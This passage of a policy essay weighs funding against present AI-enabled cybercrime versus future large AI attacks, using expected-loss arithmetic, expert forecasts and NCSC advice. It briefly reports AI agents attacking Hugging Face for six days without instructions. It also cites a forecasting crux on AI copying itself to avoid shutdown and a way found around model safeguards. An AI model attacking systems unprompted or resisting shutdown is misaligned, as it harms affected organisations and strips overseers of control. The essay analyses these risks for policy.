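At that point the future attack has an expected yearly loss of $100 billion, twice the loss from present misuse. Anyone who puts p between 10% and 20% should therefore regard future AI as the larger risk and still fund Programme A.

Programme A might also help against the future attack, for instance if it pays for better backups. If it cuts the possible $500 billion loss by 3%, it saves another $15 billion times p, and the tie moves:

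5 + 15p = 25p, so p = 50%

| Yearly chance of the large attack | Expected yearly loss from it | A saves, if it helps only against present misuse | A saves, if it helps against both | B saves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $25 billion | $5 billion | $5.75 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion | $5 billion | $6.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 20% | $100 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion | $5 billion |
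| 33% | $167 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 50% | $250 billion | $5 billion | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |

Someone who accepts Bridgewater's one-in-three chance of a destabilising attack, and thinks the attack would cost $500 billion, should choose B if A helps only against present misuse, but A if it also helps against such an attack. If A cut the possible loss from the attack by 5% or more, B would never be the better choice, however likely the attack.

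Experts argue mostly about p, but the result depends just as much on how well each programme works. If B cut the possible loss by 1% instead of 5%, the attack would have to be certain to happen every year for B to match A. Sarma and colleagues make the related complaint that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

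### What real forecasts suggest

Some of the invented numbers have rough counterparts in surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports answers given in May and June 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

The institute asked experts to forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that people report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is some guide to how much harm faster progress would add to ordinary crime. It leaves out any harm AI would add even with slow progress, because criminals would have AI in both cases.

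These forecasts also show a weakness in the worked example, which kept the loss from present misuse at $50 billion however fast AI progressed. A programme that prevented 10% of the crime reported to the FBI would save $4.6 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $7 billion with rapid progress. Fast progress is therefore a reason to spend more on fighting ordinary crime as well as on preparing for new kinds of attack.

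The closest figure for p covers any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that, if such an event happens, it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, or roughly 3% a year. The institute's wording could also mean that the chance of an event by 2031 is itself one in four, or about 6% a year.

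MIT's survey of 272 experts, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives figures of a similar size. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts gave a 21.5% chance, or just under 5% a year, of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities. That category includes hacking, weapons development and deception. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

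All these figures are well below the 20% at which the programmes tie, even though they cover far more than a $500 billion cyberattack, so Programme A comes out ahead with the invented savings. The figures are somewhat out of date, because the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the experts would have to raise their estimates to several times their current level to change the result, unless Programme B worked much better than the example assumes.

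### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that both programmes start working at once. If B took two years to have any effect, it would save $75 billion times p over five years, against $25 billion for A, and the value of p at which the two tie would rise from 20% to 33%. But slow preparation is also a reason to begin early, since a government that waits until the danger is obvious will have no protection for another two years. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which developments should prompt a change of plan. This works for a measure that takes weeks, such as restricting access to a model, but much less well for replacing a water company's control computers.

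Expected loss is also the same for ten yearly losses of $50 billion as for a single loss of $500 billion. Most people would rather have the ten smaller ones, which leave time to recover and learn between them. Some harm can't be undone, such as deaths in a hospital that has lost its computers, or the release of an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. A cautious government could therefore reasonably fund B even when p is below 20%, although the calculation doesn't show how far below.

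If we measure harm by total dollars lost, a $10,000 theft that a bank can absorb counts the same as one that wipes out a pensioner's savings. A programme that protects large companies will therefore tend to look better than one that protects poor people, because companies have more money to lose.

The estimates may be badly wrong. Suppose a government thinks p is equally likely to be 2% or 40%. The average is 21%, so B looks slightly better than A, with an expected saving of $5.25 billion. If tests could show which figure was right before the government chose, it would fund A at 2% and save $5 billion, or B at 40% and save $10 billion. The average saving would be $7.5 billion, so the tests would be worth up to $2.25 billion a year. Better evidence has value only if it could change which programme the government funds, and it is worth most when the programmes have similar expected savings.

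### Measures that help in both cases

The NCSC's advice of December 2026 consists largely of measures that resemble the version of Programme A that helps against both. Peter Haigh wrote it in response to the Zero Energy result, in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, he told organisations to:

- disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need it, and know who is responsible for the rest
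- find and fix vulnerabilities in connected systems within hours, not days
- watch continuously for suspicious activity and respond quickly
- be able to isolate and recover damaged systems while keeping critical services running
- take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them effectively
- use passkeys, which replace passwords with a login tied to a person's device, and keep tested backups

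Haigh acknowledged that none of this was new except the urgency. *Frontier AI*, guidance from New Zealand's NCSC, gives much the same advice and tells organisations to assume attackers will get in.

These measures would prevent a good deal of present crime. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began with attackers exploiting internet-facing software, exploiting remote-access services, sending phishing messages or misusing genuine accounts. Disconnecting systems and fixing them quickly would make the first two harder, and passkeys would help with the other two. The figure comes from the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 and doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

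The same measures should help against more capable AI, because a model can't directly attack a machine it can't reach, and a working backup is useful whoever destroyed the original. But some measures may become less effective. The newest models took over Zero Energy even though it had better protection than many real companies. Measures that limit the damage after a break-in will probably hold up better than those that only try to prevent one, although backups can't restore the privacy of stolen medical records.

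Choosing measures that work in several possible futures is a common approach when forecasts are poor. *AI preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, applies it to AI policy in general, selecting 20 options for Europe that do well in all five of its scenarios. The approach avoids relying on one forecast, but it can lead a government to neglect a measure that would be extremely valuable in one scenario and useless in the other four.

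Fixing flaws within hours would also be much faster than the 43-day median in Verizon's study. Staff would have to work nights and weekends and install updates with less testing. An organisation that can't fix every system that quickly will have to decide which to fix first. Systems that attackers can reach from the internet are a sensible place to start under almost any forecast.

### Measures that serve mainly one side

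Other measures depend much more on whether the main worry is present crime or stronger AI:

| Measure | Against present misuse | Against much more capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less internet exposure, faster fixes, isolation and recovery | Strong | Useful, though perhaps less so as AI improves |
| Slowing frontier development | Little effect, since attackers already have capable models | More time to repair systems and study the risks |
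| Restricting access to new models | Little effect on models people have already downloaded | Delays attackers, possibly by months |
| Testing before release | Little effect, except on safeguards for ordinary users | Can reveal a dangerous ability before attackers have it |
| Fraud policing | Can catch criminals and recover money | Little effect on a state or a rogue swarm |
| Help for victims | Reduces the harm after a crime | Does little to prevent a large attack |

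The table reflects a judgement about each measure's main effect, and the categories overlap. For example, investigators who learn to trace stolen money quickly will still need that skill if AI makes fraud more common. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey often expected deception with AI, such as faked voices and personalised messages, to be a main cause of future losses.

The US government has already tried restricting models. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, less than three weeks after issuing it, once its own researchers tested the safeguards and judged them extremely strong.

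According to Anthropic, the directive came after someone found a way around the safeguards, which was essentially to ask a model to fix the flaws in a piece of software. Defenders ask for the same thing every day. Anthropic also said that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them. If so, the suspension took a useful tool from defenders without keeping much from attackers.

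Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting a model is necessary but not enough, because hacking ability also depends on the tools people build around it. They want whoever assembles the whole system to be responsible for testing it. This weakens the case for relying on access limits alone, but a limit that delayed the $500 billion attack in the worked example by a year could still be very valuable.

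More restrictions seem fairly likely. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The June directive didn't count as such a restriction because both models had already been released.

### Where people have to choose

Britain's recent cybersecurity funding shows that the same spending may address both present and future AI risks. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the government has announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a new centre to identify vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the economy. Finding those vulnerabilities would help against today's criminals and stronger AI.

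The harder choice within such a budget is between finding flaws and fixing them. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, thinks organisations spend far too little and said they had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades. If he is right, the £70 million could produce a long list of flaws that organisations can't afford to fix.

Skilled staff may be scarcer than money. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. An expert who spends a week helping a hospital recover can't spend the same week designing a test for the next frontier model. A larger budget won't solve this quickly, because training experts takes years.

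Law can force a choice more abruptly, as the June directive did when it put keeping a capability from possible attackers ahead of defenders' access. The European Union has made a less obvious choice about timing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models and, if necessary, restrict their availability. But a separate law, the Digital Omnibus, postpones the rules for high-risk uses of AI, including a requirement that the systems resist attempts to manipulate them, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. Powers over the strongest models therefore came into force first, though this isn't quite a choice of future over present cyberattacks, since the postponed rules are mostly about making AI systems safe to use.

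### What happened when opponents spent eight weeks together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt, in April and May 2023, to test whether experts disagreed only because they had not heard each other's arguments. If so, a long conversation should bring them closer. An adversarial collaboration is a joint study in which people who disagree look for evidence that would change their minds.

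The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned participants were specialists. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

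The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited an outside development, the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Averaged over the possible answers, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their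 minds. A published test of self-copying, such as Anthropic could run in January, would therefore be useful to both groups, even if most of the gap remained.

Although the groups' headline numbers differed, some of their longer-term forecasts were similar. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

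The sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected a difference in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

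One of the proposed cruxes was mainly about cybersecurity, although the study as a whole was not. The crux was whether AI would play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 and a breach would also kill or injure at least 100 people by then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data, a sceptic under the alias Eve put the chance of both happening at 15%, but her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would stay at 3% either way.

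Eve's answer makes sense, because a hundred casualties are little evidence about human extinction. But a hospital's security manager would very much want to know the answer. The study therefore can't show how much its participants disagreed about cyber priorities, and some of them might have chosen the same programme for different reasons.

The sample was also small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so their failure to converge may not be typical. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the work in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, but the forecasts date from 2023, when no AI model could break into a company network on its own.

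### Different forecasts, same priority

People whose forecasts differ widely can still have similar priorities. One sceptic in the study wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Someone with that view could support a good deal of preparation despite giving a far lower estimate than the concerned group.

Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept the same forecasts may still choose differently because their values, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. A minister may care most about avoiding a national disaster, while an investor with the same forecast may care more about the potential profits from AI.

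Evidence on the role of values is mixed. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what prominent supporters and critics of AI said on Lex Fridman's podcast about existential risk, jobs and human relationships. It found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts, not morality. This result fits the adversarial collaboration's fairly well, but both studies were about how large the risks are. Values probably matter more when people decide how to spend money, because they have to compare a pensioner's losses with a bank's, or a certain harm now with a possible one later.

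### What rival authors agreed on

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree sharply about where AI is heading. In November 2025, three *AI 2027* authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor to publish *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, which lists points they agreed on. Nicholas Carlini, who later worked on Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, brought them together and wrote the first draft.

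It grew out of a two-day workshop where some of them looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. All five thought AI would remain a fairly normal technology until it reached "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if such systems arrived within ten years, the result would not be normal at all.

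Much of their agreement was about policy. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that nobody had yet solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They mentioned cyberattacks only in passing, as a threat that defenders could use AI to counter.

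It is reassuring that opponents agree, but they can still all be wrong, and one of their shared expectations already looks doubtful. They wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and wouldn't be able to work by itself for long periods. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents spent six days attacking Hugging Face without instructions.

Three of the remaining disagreements affect the choice between Programmes A and B. One is whether progress will speed up dramatically once AI can do AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that it will, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world data and testing to hold it back. Someone who agrees with *AI 2027* should expect p to rise quickly and should start now on preparations that take a long time, but someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can put more money into present defences and wait for clearer signs.

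They also disagree about how well high test scores predict performance in real work. All five see a gap, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much wider than the others do. In their view, if a model takes over Zero Energy, p should rise only a little until the model does something similar against a company that actively defends itself.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can help to manage AI even if nobody solves how to make it behave as intended. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes far more capable than people. This disagreement affects what Programme B should contain. Better containment and monitoring could remain useful for a long time if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. If *AI 2027* is right, part of the money should go to research on how to make AI pursue its operators' goals. That research would do almost nothing against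 a criminal whose AI already follows his instructions.
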